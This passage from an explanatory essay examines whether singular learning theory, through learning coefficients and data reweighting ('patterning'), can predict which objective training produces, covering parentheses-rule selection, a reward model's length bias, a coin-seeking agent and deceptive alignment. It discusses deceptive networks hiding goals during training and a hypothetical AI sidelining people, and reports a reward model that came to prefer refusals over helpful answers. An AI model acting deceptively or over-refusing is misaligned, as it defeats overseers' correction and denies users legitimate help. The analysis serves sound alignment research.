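To lower the average of φ from 0.050 to 0.046 in the example with prose and code, h must be 0.004 / (30 × 0.0008) ≈ 0.17, which means raising the share of code from 50% to about 58%. When the matrix has many rows and columns, it splits into independent links between a pattern in the data and a pattern in the network, each with a strength σ. The required reweighting is proportional to 1/σ, so changing a structure that responds weakly takes a large change in the data. If a structure has no link to any of the available data, reweighting that data cannot change it, to first order.

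Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit. They targeted the second direction that Baker and colleagues had found, so the calculation selected the tokens at the repeated-sequence end of that direction. They multiplied the loss on the most extreme of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each weight.

With weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual. The ordinary networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with weight 4 often had three. Both kinds of intervention raised the loss on unmodified text, and weight 0 raised it the most.

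A network would be expected to learn less about repetition when training ignores repeated text, and a simple rule that picked out repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well as susceptibilities. The experiment does show that susceptibilities can be used to find suitable tokens without such a rule. Calculating them took about 500 times as much compute as training the network once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, partly because a second network could learn to predict the susceptibilities.

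Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested a less obvious prediction. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied squares connect the bottom to the top, and varied the density of occupied squares between 0.35 and 0.6. The overall susceptibility reflected only how well the network was calibrated to different densities. When they restricted the measurement to squares that had to be occupied to complete a connection, it indicated that sparse grids would teach the network about connections more effectively. Networks trained mostly on sparse grids did learn to produce connected grids faster. The measurement thus correctly predicted an effect on the pace of learning, but the experiment did not address which of two solutions training selects.

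### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment in *Patterning* does concern selection. It uses a task from Li and colleagues, a group that includes Naomi Saphra, in which a transformer reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are correctly nested. "(())" is correct and "))((" is not. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- **Nested** accepts a sequence only if every closing parenthesis has an earlier partner and none stays open.
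- **Equal-Count** accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses.

The Nested and Equal-Count rules disagree only on sequences such as "))((", which have equal counts but bad nesting, and the training data contain none of these. Accuracy on such sequences can therefore be used to tell which rule a network has learned, since it is near 1 for Nested and near 0 for Equal-Count. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data fell into two groups, one near each rule, depending partly on the random initialization.

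Both rules have zero training loss, so in theory the LLC decides between them. To promote Nested, Wang and Murfet aim to lower its LLC and raise that of Equal-Count. Their matrix has one row for each rule, and under simplifying assumptions the solution is

dh ∝ χ^EQ − χ^N

An example should gain weight if its susceptibility is higher at Equal-Count networks than at Nested ones. To promote Equal-Count, the signs are reversed.

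Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of 1,024 training examples on networks that Li and colleagues had already trained. They averaged the results over the three networks closest to each rule and found two types of example with large gaps between the two averages. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, had high susceptibility at Nested networks. "Almost equal" sequences had high susceptibility at Equal-Count networks. They have two extra parentheses of one kind, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the sequence as the reverse. Both rules reject both types, so neither type gives direct evidence about which rule is intended.

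The researchers then generated thousands of new sequences of each type, used them to replace many of the original incorrect sequences, and trained 100 networks on each data set.

| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rises at Nested networks, hardly changes at Equal-Count ones | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Falls at all networks, most at Nested ones | 0.497 |

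All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" sequences learned Equal-Count. Extra "almost equal" sequences moved the results towards Nested, but many networks still learned Equal-Count.

The two rules perform equally well in training, just as "go right" and "reach the coin" do when the coin never moves. The remedy for the coin agent was to add levels where the two goals conflict. Wang and Murfet changed which rule the network learned without showing it any example where the rules give different answers. If the method worked for goals, developers could influence which goal a system learns even when they cannot construct situations where the goals conflict.

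The evidence that the LLC explains the result is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. The "almost nested" data changed the LLCs as predicted. The "almost equal" data were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count but lowered every LLC, and they favoured Nested only because its LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a linear approximation. This is plausible, since they had removed about two thirds of the original incorrect sequences. The difference between a susceptibility and the true rate of change of the LLC might also have contributed.

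A simpler explanation is also possible. The counts in an "almost equal" sequence differ by only two, which a network that counts approximately could easily miss. But closing parentheses often outnumber opening ones partway through the sequence, which clearly violates nesting. Early in training, such data may reward a network for checking the order, whatever the LLCs of the finished solutions are.

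The original results are also hard to explain by the posterior alone. With equal loss, the odds in favour of the simpler rule are roughly n^Δλ, so with 200,000 examples a difference of 1 in the LLC would give odds of 200,000 to 1. Yet some networks learned one rule and some the other. Either the two LLCs are almost identical, or the random start and the order of the data matter in ways the posterior does not capture. *Patterning* treats the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes a related limit, that susceptibilities are averages over a sampled posterior and do not measure what a network does when training continues.

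The method also required networks that had already learned each rule, so the researchers had to know both rules in advance and be able to produce such networks. Applying the method to deceptive alignment would require a deceptive network and an aligned one to measure. The two rules in this experiment are algorithms for checking parentheses, and neither involves a goal. A natural next test would use the example of the mouse whose cheese is always in the corner.

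### Removing a bias from a reward model

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) applied the method to a later phase of training and a much larger network, a reward model with nine billion parameters built on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs in which people or other models have marked one answer as better. Such models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, because the answers marked as better in the training data are often longer.

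RM-Bench, a test for this bias, has three levels. In Easy pairs the better answer is also longer or more formatted, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the average loss at each level. They aimed to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, so they computed a weight for every training pair and retrained the reward model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A second version set separate targets for five subject areas.

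| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 percentage points, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell by almost as much. Removing a bias should have roughly this effect, since a model that ignores style loses an advantage on Easy pairs. The gain on Hard pairs was very uneven, at 36 points for chat and 0.3 for code. Reweighting the pairs by length alone did far worse, so the susceptibilities reflected more than length. The researchers used RM-Bench to set the targets and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither test is fully independent.

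The intervention had one serious side effect. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy safety pairs where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace most of the drop to a small class of pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. They confirmed this with a further experiment. A penalty on length had apparently taught the model to prefer refusals. This finding led them to the version with separate targets.

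The weights computed for this model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family. Reusing the weights takes less compute than recomputing them for each model. But if the same weights work for several networks, they may reflect the data more than the internal structure of any one network, which makes the success weaker evidence for the theory.

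The parentheses result was distinctive because Wang and colleagues targeted LLCs, but in the reward model experiment they targeted losses on a benchmark instead. The benchmark contains pairs on which style and quality conflict. The reward model never trained on those pairs, but the researchers needed them to calculate the weights. Developers may have no such pairs for an objective that a system conceals.

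## Whether the programme answers the inner alignment question

When developers have no data that distinguish the objective they intended from the one a system has learned, they need a theory of which objective training is more likely to produce. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) raised this question but offered only informal arguments about simplicity. Members of Timaeus and their academic collaborators have since argued that singular learning theory can give those arguments a mathematical basis. A more sceptical view is that the theory describes how structures of every kind develop during training and adds nothing specific about objectives.

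### From data to structure to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, makes the fullest case for singular learning theory as a successor to inner alignment theory. They define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. They argue that training data shapes a model's internal structure, which in turn shapes how it behaves in new situations.

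Developers choose a network's training data rather than writing an objective into it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on good examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the data that the network in effect learns from. The data then shape the network's internal structure. Deep linear networks and small language models, for example, learn some patterns well before others. The researchers infer that some patterns are "deeper", meaning that networks learn them more readily and keep them more stably.

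Murfet, building on an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, explained to Filan why this could be bad news for alignment. Reasoning and planning help to explain an enormous range of data, while the examples of good conduct that developers add explain much less. If circumstances change, the good conduct may break down while the abilities survive. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that further fine-tuning easily undoes safety training. They also worry about harmful patterns deep in the data. For example, a system that has learned that human decisions are comparatively poor might sideline people without openly contradicting them.

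The link from data to structure is the best-supported part of the argument. The later parentheses experiment showed that changing the data can change which of two rules a network learns.

The link from structure to behaviour is harder to assess. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that networks with equal loss generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. A network's weights determine its output on every input, so this claim is trivial unless it means that some description much shorter than the full list of weights predicts what the network will do in new situations. They concede that the connection "remains to be mathematically clarified".

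The learning coefficient is the programme's main candidate for such a description, but its connection with generalisation is only partly established, even for familiar kinds of input. Watanabe's theorem about prediction error applies to a Bayesian learner that averages over the whole posterior. The evidence linking the local coefficient of a single trained network to generalisation is so far experimental, with no theoretical guarantee, as *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes.

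In the final step of the argument, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine that developers have written a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together single out one way of behaving. The aligned solution is then the unique optimum on the training data, so the developers have made no mistake in stating what they want. Even so, a simpler, misaligned solution can hold most of the posterior if data are limited. They add that companies often compress trained networks to run them on cheaper hardware, which trades some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

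This is recognisably an inner alignment failure, because the training objective is right and the trained system does something else. The paper cites "Risks from Learned Optimization" here, among other works on the complexity of human values and training's bias towards simplicity. It also cites the 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models hidden harmful behaviour. They argued that many ways of generalising fit the same training data, so judging how likely deceptive alignment is requires knowing the inductive biases of pretraining and safety fine-tuning. The paper mentions goal misgeneralization later, when it discusses reinforcement learning.

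The paper compares whole solutions, each a region of parameter space, whereas the 2019 theory divided a network into a search procedure and an objective. This avoids Hubinger's doubtful assumption that networks split neatly into parts, but it leaves nothing in the mathematics that corresponds to an "objective".

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the subject in the same way. It lists the emergence of "a hidden optimiser", which was called a mesa-optimizer in 2019, among the failures that learning theory should help to explain.

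Murfet has also suggested that the theory might predict a preference for objectives with a particular content. A solution with a small λ tolerates small errors in its weights, and he compared this to giving someone instructions, where brevity is no use if the instructions are too fragile to carry out reliably. He and his student Will Troiani proved a preference for error tolerance in a setting based on Turing machines. He speculated that if neural networks trained by reinforcement learning share this preference, they might prefer to make their environment safe for their own mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this. In 2024 he said the benefit for alignment in general was "hard to say right now".

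### The objection that the theory fits any structure

The learning coefficient is roughly a count of the directions in parameter space that the data constrain, regardless of whether those directions help to match brackets, recognise grammar or pursue a goal. The free energy formula has no term for whether a solution is an agent or whether it is aligned. When Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the simple solution misaligned and the complex one aligned, they add labels that do not come from the formula. If the simple solution were the aligned one, the same inequality would be a reason for optimism.

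Levine, who is sympathetic to the programme, argues in his survey for mathematicians that the theory gives no reason to think the selected solution does what developers intended. The solution could instead follow a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. For safety, he says, the programme has to find out whether a small λ favours mechanisms that are also interpretable and robust.

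Levine has turned the interpretability part into a mathematical problem. A network with one hidden layer learns to add two numbers modulo p. Some exact solutions are easy to read because each active neuron responds to a single frequency, and researchers have found that trained networks use essentially this method. Levine asks whether every exact solution that is near one of these and has the smallest possible LLC must have the same form. The first nontrivial case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. A counterexample would be a network that is as simple as possible by the theory's measure but doesn't use the readable method.

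The programme can usefully be compared with a theory that is openly about training dynamics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict coarse statistics of training, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They expect it to help safety indirectly, by giving regulators clear terms and by supporting mechanistic interpretability, which they liken to biology. Under this division of labour, the theory of training does not have to identify what a network is trying to do.

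A single LLC, which summarises millions of parameters in one number, would fit well into learning mechanics. Susceptibilities are more detailed, and researchers have used them to pick out circuits. But those circuits were already known or turned out to handle grammar and punctuation, so researchers have not yet learned about a model's objective from the added detail.

Generality alone does not disqualify the theory. A formula that applies to all solutions also applies to two solutions with different objectives, provided they occupy separate regions and researchers can measure both. Whether this is enough depends on how the two objectives differ.

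### Two policies with equal loss

Suppose that two policies earn exactly the same loss on the training distribution, and that the LLC of one is smaller by 1. The terms for loss cancel, and the odds in favour of the simpler policy are

odds ≈ C · n^Δλ = C · n

where C collects the terms that change little with n. If C is 1, the odds are 1,000 to 1 after a thousand examples and a million to 1 after a million. A developer who collects ten times as many coin levels with the coin always at the right-hand end multiplies the odds by ten, in favour of whichever policy had the smaller λ. If that policy is "go right", more data of this kind make the problem worse. A larger test set of the same kind won't reveal the problem either.

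Training levels with the coin somewhere else do help, and the formula gives the number needed. Suppose that one level in 10,000 has a moved coin, and that going right adds 1 unit of loss there. The average gap in loss is then 0.0001. With Δλ = 1 and C = 1, the odds become even at about 117,000 levels, of which only about 12 have a moved coin. In general, the number of contrasting examples a Bayesian learner needs to reach even odds is about Δλ · log n divided by the extra loss the wrong policy incurs on each one.

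Unlike the 2019 theory, singular learning theory defines a quantity that determines which of the two policies is preferred, predicts which one more data will favour, and estimates how many examples would reverse the result. For an ideal Bayesian learner and two clearly separate solutions, this answers the question of which one training selects.

A difference of 1 in λ can produce odds of a million to one, but in practice it is far too small to measure. The digit-recognising network that Lau and colleagues studied had an estimated λ of around 1,000, so the estimates would have to be accurate to within a tenth of a percent. In the maze experiment, the estimate for the cheese-seeking policy had a standard deviation of 85. Gradient descent also may not follow these odds.

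### Directions that training never tests

The comparison of two policies assumed that each had its own region of parameter space. They may instead share one. λ depends on the loss over the training distribution, so a parameter that affects behaviour only in other situations counts as free. A minimal coin agent shows what can follow. Let its tendency to go right be

s = a + b · z

where z is 0 if the coin is at the right-hand end and 1 if it is behind the agent. The agent goes right when s is positive and left when s is negative. Every training level has z = 0, and the loss is (a − 1)².

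Training sets a close to 1 and does not change b. The agent goes right wherever the coin is when b = 0, but turns back for a coin behind it when b = −2. The loss is zero at both values of b and at every value in between. The volume of settings with loss below ε is 2√ε times the range of b, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at every point on this line. "Go right" and "reach the coin" have the same λ because they lie in the same region.

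More data cannot distinguish between them. If the prior spreads b evenly between −3 and 3, then once a is close to 1, the posterior probability is about 2/3 for an agent that goes right and 1/3 for one that turns back. These probabilities are the same after a thousand levels as after ten million. Gradient descent never changes b, because the loss has no slope in that direction, so the agent's goal depends on b's random starting value. Adding weight decay would shrink b towards zero and reliably produce an agent that goes right.

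λ is small partly because b is free. If training also determined b, λ would be 1. A low λ can therefore be a sign that training has left the objective undetermined. Susceptibilities don't help as long as all the available data have z = 0. Reweighting those levels never changes the average of b, so patterning can't change it either.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general version of the difficulty. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but the second leads to very bad results, judged by the first, in some situation outside training. The paper proves that a training process which may return any capable agent that does well in training may then return one that pursues the second objective.

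The proof depends on the words "may return any", which a theory of inductive bias is meant to replace with probabilities. Singular learning theory supplies those probabilities when the two objectives lie in regions with different learning coefficients (λ). Along a line of equal loss like the one above, the probabilities come from the prior, or in practice from the random initialisation and weight decay.

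Real networks rarely separate so cleanly. The weights that respond to a coin in an unfamiliar place also respond to coins in familiar places, so training constrains b indirectly. This sharing is what allows networks to generalise, and the claim that structure determines generalisation is most plausible as a claim about sharing. Researchers have to determine how much sharing there is for each network and each kind of situation.

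Researchers can look for such free directions without knowing the right answer in the new situations. They could sample networks from the local posterior, as they do to estimate λ, and check whether those networks disagree about a level with the coin behind the agent. In the minimal example, about a third of the sampled networks would turn back. The sampler would have to cover the whole range of b, though, and the penalty that keeps it near the trained weights makes this harder. The check also covers only situations researchers have thought of, and it can show that the objective is unsettled but not which objective the trained network has.

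### An honest policy and a deceptive one

Deceptive alignment is harder still, because the deceptive policy deliberately matches the aligned one throughout training. Hubinger argued in 2022 that the deceptive network has the shorter code because it doesn't need to store the intended objective. Replacing code length with λ changes this argument.

If a deceptive network behaves well in training whatever its hidden goal is, the parameters that determine the goal are as free as b was, so the content of the goal adds nothing to λ. An honest network uses its objective to choose its actions, so errors in the objective raise the loss and training constrains the relevant parameters. Near an ordinary minimum, each constrained direction adds 1/2 to λ. This difference counts in favour of the deceptive network, as in Hubinger's version.

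The reasoning behind the deception may increase λ, however. In every training situation, the network has to conclude that good behaviour serves its goal, and act on that conclusion. If small changes to the weights would disrupt this, those weights are constrained too. Hubinger replies that extra reasoning takes more computation, not longer code. This does not settle the matter, because λ depends on how precisely the weights must be set for the reasoning to work. The reply still has some force, because a capable network needs to plan for its ordinary tasks anyway, and directions in weight space that those tasks already constrain do not increase λ further.

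Suppose, using invented numbers, that storing the intended objective pins down 200 directions, which adds 100 to the honest network's λ. If the deceptive network's extra reasoning pins down 150, it adds 75 to that network's λ, and the deceptive network is simpler by 25. If it pins down 250, the honest network is simpler by 25. With a million examples and equal loss, a difference of 25 means odds of about 10¹⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of the simpler network. Nobody knows either number of directions for any network, so the theory makes Hubinger's uncertain comparison extremely sensitive to quantities that are just as uncertain.

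To rank the two policies, researchers would have to have, or measure, all of the following:

- **A matched pair.** They need an honest network and a deceptive one with the same architecture and the same behaviour on the training distribution.
- **The loss gap.** With a million examples and Δλ = 1, a gap of only 0.000014 in average loss is enough to cancel the effect of λ. A deceptive network that slipped very occasionally could lose on loss alone.
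- **Both learning coefficients.** The estimates have to use the same data and the same sampler settings, and their errors must be smaller than the difference between the two networks.
- **How often training arrives at each.** The posterior says which kind of network is more probable, but ordinary training may reach the two at quite different rates.

No study appears to have done this. The main obstacle is the lack of the matched pair. Researchers can train a model to hide harmful behaviour, but they do it with data that reward the hidden behaviour, so the result may not resemble a deceptive network that arose by itself. The size of modern networks is a lesser obstacle. Ji and colleagues note that others have applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to the reward model with nine billion.

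Anna Soligo and colleagues made the closest comparison, between broad and narrow misalignment in fine-tuned models, but they did not measure the LLC. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they argue that the broad solution also has a lower loss. If so, the loss could explain why training tends to reach it, and λ might not be needed. These models also misbehave openly, so we would learn little about deception by comparing their λ.

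Even a successful ranking would give only the probability that training produces one kind of network or the other. To tell whether a particular network is deceptive, developers would have to look inside it. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's warning that inspecting a singular model's parameters cannot show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because a parameter's role isn't uniquely determined.

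### The coin game in one dimension

Levine's one-dimensional coin problem reduces the question to one a mathematician could solve. A two-layer network chooses between left and right, and learns to imitate optimal play with the logistic loss, a standard loss for binary choices. The coin is at the right-hand end except in a share ε of training episodes, where its position is random. Levine asks for the probability, over random initializations, that the trained network goes right when the coin is on its left, as a function of ε, the network's width and the way the input encodes the positions.

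This is a precise form of the inner alignment question. Both objectives are explicit, and training doesn't distinguish between them at ε = 0. A solution would be a formula for how often training produces the wrong one.

A short calculation shows how the encoding of the input alone can decide what a linear policy does. Let d be the number of squares from the agent to the coin, negative if the coin is on the left. The network receives two inputs, a constant 1 and the distance multiplied by a scale factor k, and goes right if

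w₁ + w₂ · k · d > 0

With ε = 0, d is always at least 1 and the correct move is always to the right. On data like these, gradient descent with the logistic loss approaches the same direction of (w₁, w₂) from any starting point. This direction maximises the smallest training score for weights of a given length. The smallest score is w₁ + k · w₂, at d = 1, so the best direction is (1, k) and the score is proportional to 1 + k² · d.

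| Scale factor k | Score is proportional to | Coin 3 squares to the left | Coin 6 squares to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.01d | Goes right | Goes right |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.25d | Goes right | Goes to the coin |
| 1 | 1 + d | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |

All three agents saw the same levels and imitated them perfectly. They differ only in the units of the distance they received, which a programmer might choose without thinking. The middle agent doesn't cleanly have either objective, since it follows the coin only if the coin is far enough away.

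In the same linear example, if the coin sometimes appears one square to the left, the largest margin now requires w₁ = 0, and the agent always goes to the coin. This holds for any frequency ε above zero if training runs long enough, though a smaller ε should require longer training.

Levine says that the standard infinite-width limits of neural networks also follow the linear answer, if training converges as those limits assume. For finite width, the problem is open at every ε. Levine lists it in MAIS (Math for AI Safety), a public repository he set up to draw mathematicians into the field. AI systems generated much of the repository's material. No solution appears to have been published by early December 2026.

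The LLC also can't distinguish the agents in the linear case. It is not defined for the logistic loss on these data, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the weights grow. Even with a loss that had a minimum, the LLC would be the same in all three rows of the table, although the agents do different things. This is because multiplying an input by k has the same effect as multiplying the weight on that input by k, and Lau and colleagues proved that such a change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. The prior does change with the units, but in the free energy formula it affects only the bounded remainder.

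The argument also applies to Levine's two-layer network, whose first layer likewise has separate weights for each input. If the units matter there as well, λ alone cannot solve the coin problem. A solution would need something that depends on the coordinates in which gradient descent runs, such as the size of the initial weights or the path of training.

### Knobs and settings

The researchers behind the programme now describe it as one part of a larger effort. In 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute founded Resolution, a nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and the founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden. They want principled reasons to expect that alignment observed in training and testing will carry over to situations that developers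 cannot control, which is a more general form of the inner alignment question.

Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, more than a thousand times what Timaeus started with in 2023. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million is conditional on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The stated purpose is to make progress towards higher confidence in alignment, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Much of the plan depends on AI systems doing a large share of the research, with proofs and experiments to check their work.

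The founders write in the launch post that singular learning theory, with the experiments built on it, "cannot itself provide the full picture". It might provide the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to most influence a model's behaviour, but not the settings, meaning what that behaviour should be. Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge.

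In 2019 terminology, choosing the settings is mostly an outer alignment problem, since it concerns what developers should ask for. Inner alignment theory took the training objective as given, so the programme loses little as its successor by giving up that choice. The claim about knobs is more relevant here, though modest. Knowing when an intervention would have the most effect is useful, but it is not enough to predict which objective will result if nobody intervenes.

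The founders think the dependence runs in both directions. They write that scalable oversight faces obstacles unless researchers understand which heuristics a model is likely to learn. A debate could have a safe outcome in theory that training never reaches, and they hope to use learning theory to work out which outcomes are reachable. That would require the kind of prediction that researchers still cannot make for a coin on a line. The founders do not claim to be close to it. They say they are pursuing several approaches at once because they know of no single one that is highly likely to succeed.
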